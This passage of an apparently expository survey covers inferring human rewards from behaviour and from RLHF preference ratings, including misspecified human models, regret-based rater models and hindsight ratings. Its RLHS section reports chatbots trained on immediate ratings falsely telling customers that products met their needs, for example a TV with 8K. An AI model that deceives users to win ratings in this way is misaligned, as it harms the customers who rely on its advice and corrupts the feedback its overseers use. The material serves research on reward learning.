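The extreme fit differs from the modest one by a loss of 90 followed by a gain of 100 one step later. These cancel out at the assumed discount factor of 0.9, so the observer can't detect the difference. At her real discount factor they add up to a loss of 5, which makes going straight to work look better than swimming. The problem remains even if the observer's error is smaller. If her discount factor were 0.89, a loss of 900 followed by a gain of 1,000 would add up to a loss of 10.

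Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if potential shaping doesn't affect the policy a human model predicts, any error in the discount factor, however small, removes the guarantee of finding the best policy. This applies to all three standard models, in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

The same happens if the observer is wrong about the transitions, also called the dynamics. Suppose it rains on half of all grey mornings and the woman with the umbrella knows this, but the observer thinks the chance is 40%. If arriving wet is worth −5 to her and arriving dry is worth 0, then leaving the umbrella at home is worth −2.5, ignoring discounting. The observer could explain this value with −6.25 for arriving wet and 0 for arriving dry, which is roughly right, but also with +50 for arriving wet and −37.5 for arriving dry. At the real chance of rain, the second pair would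 make leaving the umbrella at home worth +6.25.

### Measuring the distance

The 2022 paper sorts inferred rewards only into right and wrong. Skalse and Abate acknowledge there that if the discount factor is nearly right, the inferred ranking will "presumably" be similar to the true one. Their later paper tests this with a measure called the STARC distance. To calculate it, they first replace each reward function with the smallest one that differs from it only by potential shaping and by moving reward between outcomes. They then scale both to length 1 and take half the distance between them:

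$$d(R_1,R_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \hat R_1 - \hat R_2 \rVert$$

A distance of 0 means the two reward functions rank all policies alike, 1 means their rankings are exactly opposite, and about 0.5 means the rankings are unrelated. The distance also gives an upper limit on how much a person can lose, relative to the most she could lose, when someone optimises the wrong reward function. In the swimmer's choice between two actions, evaluated at her own discount factor, the modest fit is at distance 0 from her true rewards and the extreme fit is at distance 1.

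Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor or the dynamics are wrong by any amount, an observer using a standard model can't guarantee a distance below 0.5. So the hope expressed in the earlier paper may be reasonable for a typical person, but it isn't guaranteed to hold.

They also consider human models that are wrong in some other way but always predict nearly the right policy. No guarantee is possible here either for the Boltzmann rule or any other model in which the policy changes smoothly with the rewards. If swimming were worth 0.01 to the woman, she would swim on 50.25% of mornings, and if it were worth −0.01, on 49.75%. A tiny error in the model could lead the observer to confuse the two rewards, although they rank swimming and not swimming in opposite orders.

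With $\beta = 1$, mistaking one for the other would do her almost no harm. The STARC distance between them is still 1, because it ignores the overall size of the rewards. Ignoring size is partly justified, since an observer who doesn't know $\beta$ can't tell a woman who hardly cares from one who cares a great deal but chooses erratically. Excluding very small reward functions doesn't solve the problem, because potential shaping can make a reward function large without changing anyone's behaviour.

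The later paper identifies which errors are safe. For models like the Boltzmann rule, an error is safe if the person always behaves as the model would predict for someone with slightly different rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes an error of this kind and proves that the learned reward function works in new environments about as well as the slightly different reward function that explains the person's behaviour. This assumption fits someone who is a little mistaken about her goal better than it fits someone who plans badly.

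### Hong, Bhatia and Dragan's worst case

Hong and colleagues describe the reward function by a few numbers, $\theta$, and measure the error in the inferred reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true values of $\theta$. They measure the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the actions the person takes, of the logarithm of the ratio of each action's true probability to its predicted probability. It is zero when the predictions are perfect.

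In one worst-case example, a person chooses any number $a$ between 0 and 1 and gets a reward of $a^\theta(1-a)^{1-\theta}$. She prefers low numbers if $\theta$ is near 0 and high ones if it is near 1. Suppose $\theta$ is near 0 and she follows the Boltzmann rule, except that numbers within half a trillionth of 1 are a billion times as likely as the rule predicts. She still picks one of them only about three times in 10,000, so an observer who assumes the Boltzmann rule has an almost perfect model of her. But if he sees only one choice and it is 1, he concludes that $\theta$ is near 1, which is as wrong as he could be.

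Hong and colleagues prove that such a person exists for any set of observations, whenever actions can vary continuously. But they construct the person after fixing the observations, with an unusual fondness for exactly those actions. They consider this unlikely in practice. In the example, an observer who saw thousands of choices would mostly see low numbers.

### When the error stays in proportion

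The good news depends on a condition called strong log-concavity. As the reward numbers vary, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least $c$. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues then prove that, on average over datasets,

$$\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c} \times \text{(KL divergence of the human model)}$$

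where $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred reward and $\theta^*$ the true one. The observer picks the reward that fits best under his slightly wrong model. The true reward can fit worse than that, but only by as much as the model is wrong. Since the fit gets worse quickly as he moves away from the best reward, the true one must be close by.

Suppose the observer knows that the swim has a reward of −4 and that the later reward is between 4 and 6. Only the modest fit is now possible, so he infers 5.67 instead of 6, an error of 0.33. The KL divergence is 0.008 and $c$ is about 0.13, so the theorem's upper bound on the error is 0.35. If her real discount factor were 0.89, he would infer 5.93.

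The theorem limits the squared error in the inferred reward to a constant multiple of the human model's error, measured by KL divergence. To halve the limit on the reward error, researchers would have to reduce the KL divergence to a quarter.

The condition can fail in ordinary settings. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid where going up is worth the larger of $\theta$ and $10-\theta$. Going up is best when $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so an observer who sees someone go up can't tell whether $\theta$ is high or low. Many real choices are like this. For example, a road out of town may lead to several places a driver could want to visit. Skalse and Abate object that the paper doesn't establish how often the condition holds. They also object to measuring the distance between reward numbers. Doubling every reward produces a large distance without changing any ranking,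 while reversing a set of tiny rewards produces a small distance even though it reverses the ranking.

### Short-sightedness and false dynamics

The KL divergence is hard to know in advance, so Hong and colleagues replace it with simpler quantities for two common errors. If the person's discount factor is $\gamma^*$ and the observer assumes $\tilde\gamma$, the divergence is at most

$$\frac{2|A|R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|$$

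where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. If the person has a false belief about the dynamics, as in Reddy and colleagues' work on the thermostat problem, it is at most

$$\frac{2|A|R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P$$

where $\Delta_P$ is the largest total difference, for any action, between the transition probabilities she believes in and those the observer assumes. In both cases the limit shrinks to zero as the mistake does. It also grows as the discount factors approach 1, because an error then affects the value of many more future steps.

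These limits are too loose to predict the size of the error. For the swimmer, the first formula allows a divergence of 80, about 10,000 times the actual divergence. The limits do show that, if the log-concavity condition holds, a better estimate of someone's short-sightedness eventually helps, but they don't show that any particular estimate is good enough.

### Tests in grids and Lunar Lander

Experiments by Hong and colleagues give a better idea of typical errors. They began with three grids of 32 squares, where simulated people could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer square worth 1. Lava squares trapped anyone who entered them, and 30% of moves went in the wrong direction. Some of the simulated people underestimated how often moves went wrong, which made them too keen on the distant goal. Others discounted the future too steeply and preferred the nearer square. The observer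 inferred how much the goal was worth by assuming that people planned noisily but were otherwise unbiased. In both cases, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward, and the reward error grew more slowly than the divergence between the assumed and actual human models.

They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Reddy and colleagues used. The landing pad's position varied, and the observer had to infer where the player was trying to land. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines pushed the craft, and others had not finished learning the game.

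In the test with real people, ten players provided demonstrations, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate the players' pooled behaviour, then gave the observer several human models that mixed this network with a near-perfect player. The more weight a model gave to the network, the closer the observer's estimate was to the true landing place.

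This is encouraging, but the test made improvement easy. Each change moved the model directly towards the correct one, whereas a researcher who adds a bias to a human model doesn't know whether it brings the model closer to the truth. The network also replaced the players, so the observer had to explain an imitation of their pooled behaviour instead of what any one person did. And every experiment had only one unknown number, so nothing like the extreme fit could occur.

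Other evidence suggests that better human models help. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong human models led to large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate models reduced those errors.

### How both results can be true

The swimmer's case fits both theories. If only the later reward is unknown, the observer's error is small and shrinks as his assumed discount factor approaches her real one. If both rewards are unknown, he can't exclude the extreme fit, because every pair of rewards worth 1.1 at a factor of 0.9 explains her behaviour equally well. Moving between these pairs doesn't worsen the fit, so $c$ is zero and Hong and colleagues' theorem puts no limit on the error. They also assume that only one reward function fits best, which excludes this case.

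The observer's risk of going badly wrong depends on which rewards he considers plausible. Suppose he starts with separate bell-shaped beliefs about the two rewards, both centred on zero. If their standard deviation is 10, then after watching her he gives a 0.2% probability to pairs that would rank going straight to work above swimming at her real discount factor. If it is 100, the probability is 39%. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their definition covers the worst case, so a single far-fetched pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee. They suggest considering only likely reward functions, but this requires the true one to be among them.

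The theories also measure different things. Both fits correctly predict that she swims on 75% of mornings. As long as the observer keeps using a discount factor of 0.9 and her circumstances stay the same, he will also advise her correctly, because swimming has a positive value under either fit. The fits give different results when he corrects the discount factor or her circumstances change. If the later reward came two steps after the swim instead of one, she would swim on 58% of mornings, but the modest fit predicts 64% and the extreme fit almost none.

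### Knowing only that someone is somewhat short-sighted

Suppose the observer knows how much the swimmer dislikes the swim itself, but knows only that her discount factor is between 0.8 and 0.95. He can repeat the calculation for every factor in that range. The later reward comes out between 5.4 and 6.4, and swimming is worthwhile even without any discounting. Hong and colleagues' optimism applies in this situation, and learning more about her short-sightedness would further narrow the range of possible rewards.

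If he knows neither reward, he needs a limit on how large the rewards can be as well as a better estimate of her discount factor. The less accurate his estimate is, the lower that limit has to be. If he assumes 0.9 and her factor is really 0.85, the ranking reverses only when the later reward is above 22, so a limit of 20 is enough. If her factor is 0.8, the ranking reverses above 11, so a limit of 20 is too high.

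"Somewhat short-sighted" might also mean that she looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. If the later reward lies beyond those steps, she swims on 2% of mornings. An observer who knows the swim is worth −4 and assumes a discount factor of 0.9 would infer that she gets no benefit from it later. Hong and colleagues' formula for short-sightedness compares two discount factors, so it doesn't cover this error. The limit that Skalse and Abate proved for non-exponential discounting also applies to people who look a fixed number of steps ahead, even if the observer has the correct human model.

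Skalse and Abate cite work by Cao and colleagues showing that observing behaviour in several environments can narrow down the reward function. For example, the observer might see the swimmer swim on 75%, 58% and 42% of mornings when the later reward comes one, two and three steps after the swim. The logarithm of her odds of swimming falls by 0.765 and then by 0.650. The second fall is 0.85 times the first, and this ratio is her discount factor, which he can calculate without knowing $\beta$ or either reward. If he also knows $\beta$, he can work out both rewards exactly. The calculation assumes that she discounts exponentially, which he could check by adding a fourth delay. A sudden drop to 2% would suggest a fixed window instead.

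## Raters who compare short clips and chatbot answers

Developers of robots and chatbots more often learn people's preferences by asking them to judge what a machine has done than by watching them act. A rater sees two short clips of a robot, or two answers from a chatbot, and picks the one she prefers. Developers use many such choices to fit a *reward model*, usually a neural network, which scores each step or answer so that the options raters picked tend to score higher. They then train the machine to earn high scores. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback.

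This too requires a human model, usually the Boltzmann choice rule applied to whole clips:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}(A)\,-\,\text{score}(B))}}$$

Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the raters' recorded choices most probable. The result depends on what the score is supposed to measure.

### Two ways to judge a clip

Most methods assume that a clip's score is the sum of the rewards within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. They call this shortfall *regret*. When actions have certain results, it is

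$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \Big[\sum_t r_t + V(\text{end})\Big]$$

where $V$ is the most reward still available from a position. The score is the regret with its sign reversed.

Suppose a robot starts six steps from a goal worth 10 points and loses 1 point for every step it takes. A rater compares two clips, one in which the robot takes three steps towards the goal and one in which it takes three steps away.

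| | Towards the goal | Away from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Most reward available at the start | 4 | 4 |
| Reward summed within the clip | −3 | −3 |
| Most reward available at the end | 7 | 1 |
| Regret | 0 | 6 |
| Chance a rater prefers it, judging by summed reward | 50% | 50% |
| Chance a rater prefers it, judging by regret | 99.8% | 0.2% |

A rater who adds up the rewards in each clip has no reason to prefer either one, because neither shows the robot reaching the goal. She gives no weight to anything after the clip's last step, like a planner with a truncated horizon.

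Knox and colleagues tested which model fits people better by teaching online participants a game in which a van earns 50 for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep and is penalized for each step. The participants then compared pairs of three-step clips. Since the experimenters had set the rewards, they could test both models without inferring what people wanted. Across 1,812 choices by 50 people, the average misfit was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for tossing a coin. The regret model typically gave people's actual choices a probability of about 57%, and the summed-reward model about 54%. The regret model therefore described people's choices better, but it left most of the variation unexplained.

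Knox and colleagues also used the choices to learn rewards. With roughly 20 to 90 comparisons, the regret model was more likely than the summed-reward model to produce a van that drove almost perfectly. With 180 or more, both models always did. But they had collected some of the clips specifically to help the summed-reward model, and without those clips its van did worse than one driving at random.

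If raters judge clips by summed reward, even unlimited comparisons can fail to reveal the best policy. Suppose a gamble has equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10, and declining it is worth 0. A rater who judges by summed reward and never makes mistakes ranks the win first, declining second and the loss third, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. Yet the gamble is worth taking only if the win is above 10. A rater who judges by regret assesses the decision regardless of luck, so she prefers both gambling clips to declining if the win is worth 11, and declining to both if it is worth 9. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always reveal the best policies, provided that raters know what the best behaviour is.

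### Reading one kind of judgement as the other

If raters judge by regret but the observer assumes they add up rewards, he will learn the wrong rewards. In the example, he can explain their choices by giving each step towards the goal a reward of 0 and each step away a reward of −2. These numbers are the *advantages* of the two actions, meaning how much each one loses compared with the best action available. The true rewards are −1 for either step and 10 for reaching the goal.

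Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) that a machine trained on exact advantages still behaves optimally. In every position, the best action scores 0 and anything else scores less, so the robot goes straight to the goal.

However, when both clips have the same number of steps, adding a constant to every step leaves the comparison unchanged. The observer could equally learn 1.5 for each step towards the goal and −0.5 for each step away. A robot trained on those numbers would walk back and forth for ever, gaining 1 on each round trip, because reaching the goal would end the game. If the constant is too low, the robot hurries to finish tasks it should continue.

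One remedy is to include clips in which the task ends early and the robot then sits idle, with the reward for idling fixed at 0. This brings the score of the best action closer to 0, though not all the way. In 1,080 simulated runs, treating the learned advantages as rewards changed performance in only 75. In 73 of those, whether the robot could gain reward by going in circles correctly predicted whether performance would improve or worsen. All the choices in this study came from simulated raters who judged by regret.

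The mistake is therefore often harmless, but learned advantages, like the rewards from Rawat and Rust's logarithm trick, fail when the surroundings change. A robot that simply picks the highest-scoring step would walk into a new wall between it and the goal.

### When a means becomes an end

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a case in which the same kind of mistake is disastrous. Its abstract, three-state example could describe a woman's holidays. Each day at home is worth 0 and brings a 1 in 50 chance of being able to travel. When she travels, she spends a day queueing at the airport (−1), has a day's holiday (20) and goes home. If she goes whenever she can, she averages about 0.37 a day.

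Raters may prefer a clip of her in the queue to one of her at home, because the queue leads to a holiday. Suppose the reward model therefore gives the queue a reward of 1. An assistant that maximises this score will keep her in the queue forever, since queueing scores 1 a day and taking holidays scores only about 0.40. Her true average is then −1, the worst possible.

Marklund and colleagues prove that the standard method makes this mistake when raters compare single moves by everything they expect to follow. The reward it learns for each state is that state's long-term value, up to a constant. They also prove that even a slight mixture of value and reward can be enough if the true goal is sufficiently rewarding and sufficiently hard to revisit.

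This result is compatible with the finding that learned advantages are usually harmless, because the two concern different kinds of reward. An advantage scores an action, so staying in the queue scores less than boarding the plane. In Marklund and colleagues' work, the learned rewards are attached to states, so she keeps receiving reward for as long as she stands in the queue. Their results are mathematical, and they expect real reward models to mix means and ends less neatly than their definition requires.

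### Raters with false beliefs

The regret model also has a weakness, because it assumes that raters know the best behaviour. Suppose the rater of the two robot clips wrongly believes there is a shortcut behind the robot, and so thinks the wandering clip ends one step from the goal. She will prefer that clip 88% of the time. An observer who knows the map, and thinks she does too, will infer that she likes something in that direction.

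Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, avoid this by letting the rater have her own estimate, $\hat V$, of what will follow:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t r_t + \hat V(\text{end})$$

The observer infers her estimates and her rewards together. He can separate them by looking at her choices between two clips that end in the same place, because her estimate is the same for both clips and only the rewards differ. If she prefers a short route to a long one with the same end, he learns that she dislikes extra steps, whatever she believes about shortcuts. Marklund and Van Roy prove that the inferred rewards are correct even if her beliefs are false. They assume that she judges each clip by the future she imagines following it, and that she imagines that future consistently. In their simulations, the method recovered the rewards of raters with mistaken beliefs.

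Developers could also try to change how raters judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of doing this with people playing the delivery game. Showing participants each clip's summed reward or regret made their choices agree more with whichever number they saw. Teaching people to calculate the number themselves also worked, but only those taught to add up rewards kept using the method when they rated clips from a different game. The others may have stopped because working out regret tired them. Changing the wording of the question helped in some cases.

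Making raters fit the model doesn't guarantee better rewards. People who had learned to add up rewards matched the summed-reward model more closely, but the rewards inferred from their choices led to comparatively poor driving.

For chatbots, the difference between the two models has mattered less because developers have usually treated each answer as a clip with a single step and ignored the rest of the conversation. In their 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues point out that the learned score then works equally well as a reward or as an advantage, and the training code is the same. The difference would matter more if developers used the scores to plan whole conversations.

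### Ratings given before the consequences

Even a single answer can have consequences that the rater must guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) studies this with chatbots that give consumer advice. In the main setting, a customer chooses between three products. The chatbot sees a table of the products' features, but the customer doesn't, so she has to ask.

One simulated customer needed a television with 8K resolution and wanted the cheapest one. Two models had 8K, at $1,860 and $1,438. A third cost $1,010, but the table didn't specify its resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told her the third also had 8K, and she bought it.

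Immediate ratings encourage answers like this because the customer gives her rating before she gets the television home. Her rating includes an estimate of what will follow, as in Marklund and Van Roy's model, but here she bases that estimate on information from the chatbot. The chatbot can therefore earn a better rating by giving better advice or by raising her expectations, and a false "yes" raises them more easily than an honest "not specified".

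To fix this, Liang and colleagues show raters the outcome before they compare the two conversations. After the customer decides, a language model simulates what happens next, such as her discovering that the television doesn't have 8K. The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed, so overselling no longer improves the score. The method can still work when the simulator makes mistakes, as long as the chatbot's answers don't influence those mistakes.

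How much this helps depends on how many later steps the rater sees. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. According to a bound in the paper, rewards beyond the simulated outcome can shift the comparison by up to 9 if the rater sees no later steps, about 3.1 if she sees ten, and less than 0.05 if she sees fifty.

Liang and colleagues used a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to simulate the customers, the raters and the outcomes, producing 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of advice. They gave each customer a utility of −1 for buying something that didn't meet their requirement and 0 for buying nothing. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the $1,860 television would score 0.77. In one test, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings achieved an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its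 customers' average utility was −0.71. A chatbot trained on hindsight ratings had a lower average rating, 0.41, but its customers' average utility was 0.18.

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 real people. Each person received a shopping requirement, consulted one of the chatbots through pre-written replies, and rated it before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement:

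| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most for anyone who relies on immediate ratings, because it shows almost no sign that one chatbot was misleading people. The participants did have to decide whether to believe the chatbot, which is what the experiment was about, although they weren't spending their own money or following their own tastes.

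The evidence that simulated raters can replace real ones is weaker. In a separate study, 30 people judged each of ten pairs of conversations, and the language model agreed with the majority on all ten. If its true rate of agreement were 75%, it would still agree on all ten about 6% of the time. Taking the majority view also hides any disagreement among the raters. The chatbots in these tests were small models from 2023 and 2024, so the results don't show how large the effect would be in current ones.

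Raters with hindsight can also miss a chatbot's false claims. In the version that Liang and colleagues tested on people, customers found out only about the product they had bought. A simulated customer asked for a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot told her that only the $950 one did. She bought it and it met her requirement, so nothing she saw afterwards would have led her to complain. To catch the false claim, the rater would need to see what would have happened if she had bought the $770 model.

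### Proposals that are hard to check

People may also reject a good suggestion because checking it takes too much effort. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model a person who accepts or rejects an assistant's proposed changes to something she is working on, such as a piece of code. She accepts with probability

$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa[\Delta V \,-\, \rho\, g(d)]}}$$

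where $\Delta V$ is how much better the change would make things for her, $d$ is how far it is from what she has now, $g$ turns that distance into a checking burden, and $\rho$ is how strongly the burden puts her off. The number $\kappa$ plays the part of $\beta$ in the Boltzmann rule. The formula comes from Ortega and Braun's account of costly thinking, with a default that leans further towards rejection as the change gets bigger.

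Suppose $\kappa = 1$, $\rho = 0.3$ and the burden is the square of the distance. She accepts a small fix with a distance of 1 and a benefit of 1 about 67% of the time, but she accepts a rewrite with a distance of 4 and a benefit of 4 only 31% of the time, because the weighted burden of 4.8 outweighs the benefit. An observer who left out the burden would conclude that the rewrite makes her code worse by 0.8. If the assistant offered the same rewrite as four small fixes, she would accept each of them 67% of the time.

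Rejections can therefore help the assistant learn. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the proposals that reveal most about $\rho$ are ones the person will probably reject. An assistant that only makes proposals she is likely to accept may never find out how large a change she is willing to check.

They tested this on simulated users, each with one of four hidden goals, and allowed the assistant five proposals. When proposals were hard to check, an assistant that looked two proposals ahead reached the user's goal 51.5% of the time. One that modelled the burden of checking but considered only the next proposal did so 21.5% of the time, and one that always proposed whatever seemed most valuable never did. The first two assistants both modelled the burden, so most of the difference between them comes from planning ahead. When checking was easier, the new method had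 no advantage. The simulated users followed the assistant's formula exactly, and the work does not show that distance is a good measure of what real people find hard to check.

### Rules that people use to compare options

Raters can also simplify the options before comparing them. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) studies people deciding which of two patients should receive a kidney. In earlier interviews, some people said they cared whether a patient had any dependents but ignored how many. A standard model that gives each dependent the same weight can't represent this.

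Cousins and colleagues therefore model the choice in two stages. The person first converts each feature $x_i$ into a number by her own rule, $h_i$, then adds up the numbers and compares the totals:

$$P(x \text{ chosen over } y) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \big[h_i(x_i) - h_i(y_i)\big]\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability, for instance by the Boltzmann rule. Each rule $h_i$ can have a threshold, level off or ignore a feature, and it can also depend on another feature. If every $h_i$ is a straight line, this becomes the standard model.

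The table shows how often each model predicted choices that the researchers had kept out of its training:

| | First study (15 people) | Second study (40 people) | Five simulated deciders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Standard model with fixed weights | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For real people, the two-stage model predicts hardly any better than the standard one. Its clearest advantage is with the simulated deciders, whose rules the researchers programmed from people's descriptions of how they decide. For one of these deciders, the model correctly identified that any number of dependents counted the same and that waiting time mattered only above six years. As with the student and her exam, two models can predict about equally well but explain the choices differently. The researchers can check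 those explanations only for the simulated deciders, because only their rules are known.

According to the two-stage model, one real participant, P4, cared much more about the difference between no dependents and one than between one and two, and considered how many years of life a transplant would add, but only for patients without dependents. The model predicted 78% of P4's choices, compared with 76% for the standard model.

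But a correct account of P4's rule wouldn't settle what P4 values. P4 may believe that a parent of four has no stronger claim than a parent of one. Or P4 might give the larger family priority after more thought, and have ignored the number of children only to make a hard comparison easier. A hospital system that copied the rule would match P4's values in the first case but repeat P4's shortcut in the second. The hospital could find out which is true by showing P4 two patients who differ only in how many children they have and asking whether the rule gives the right answer.
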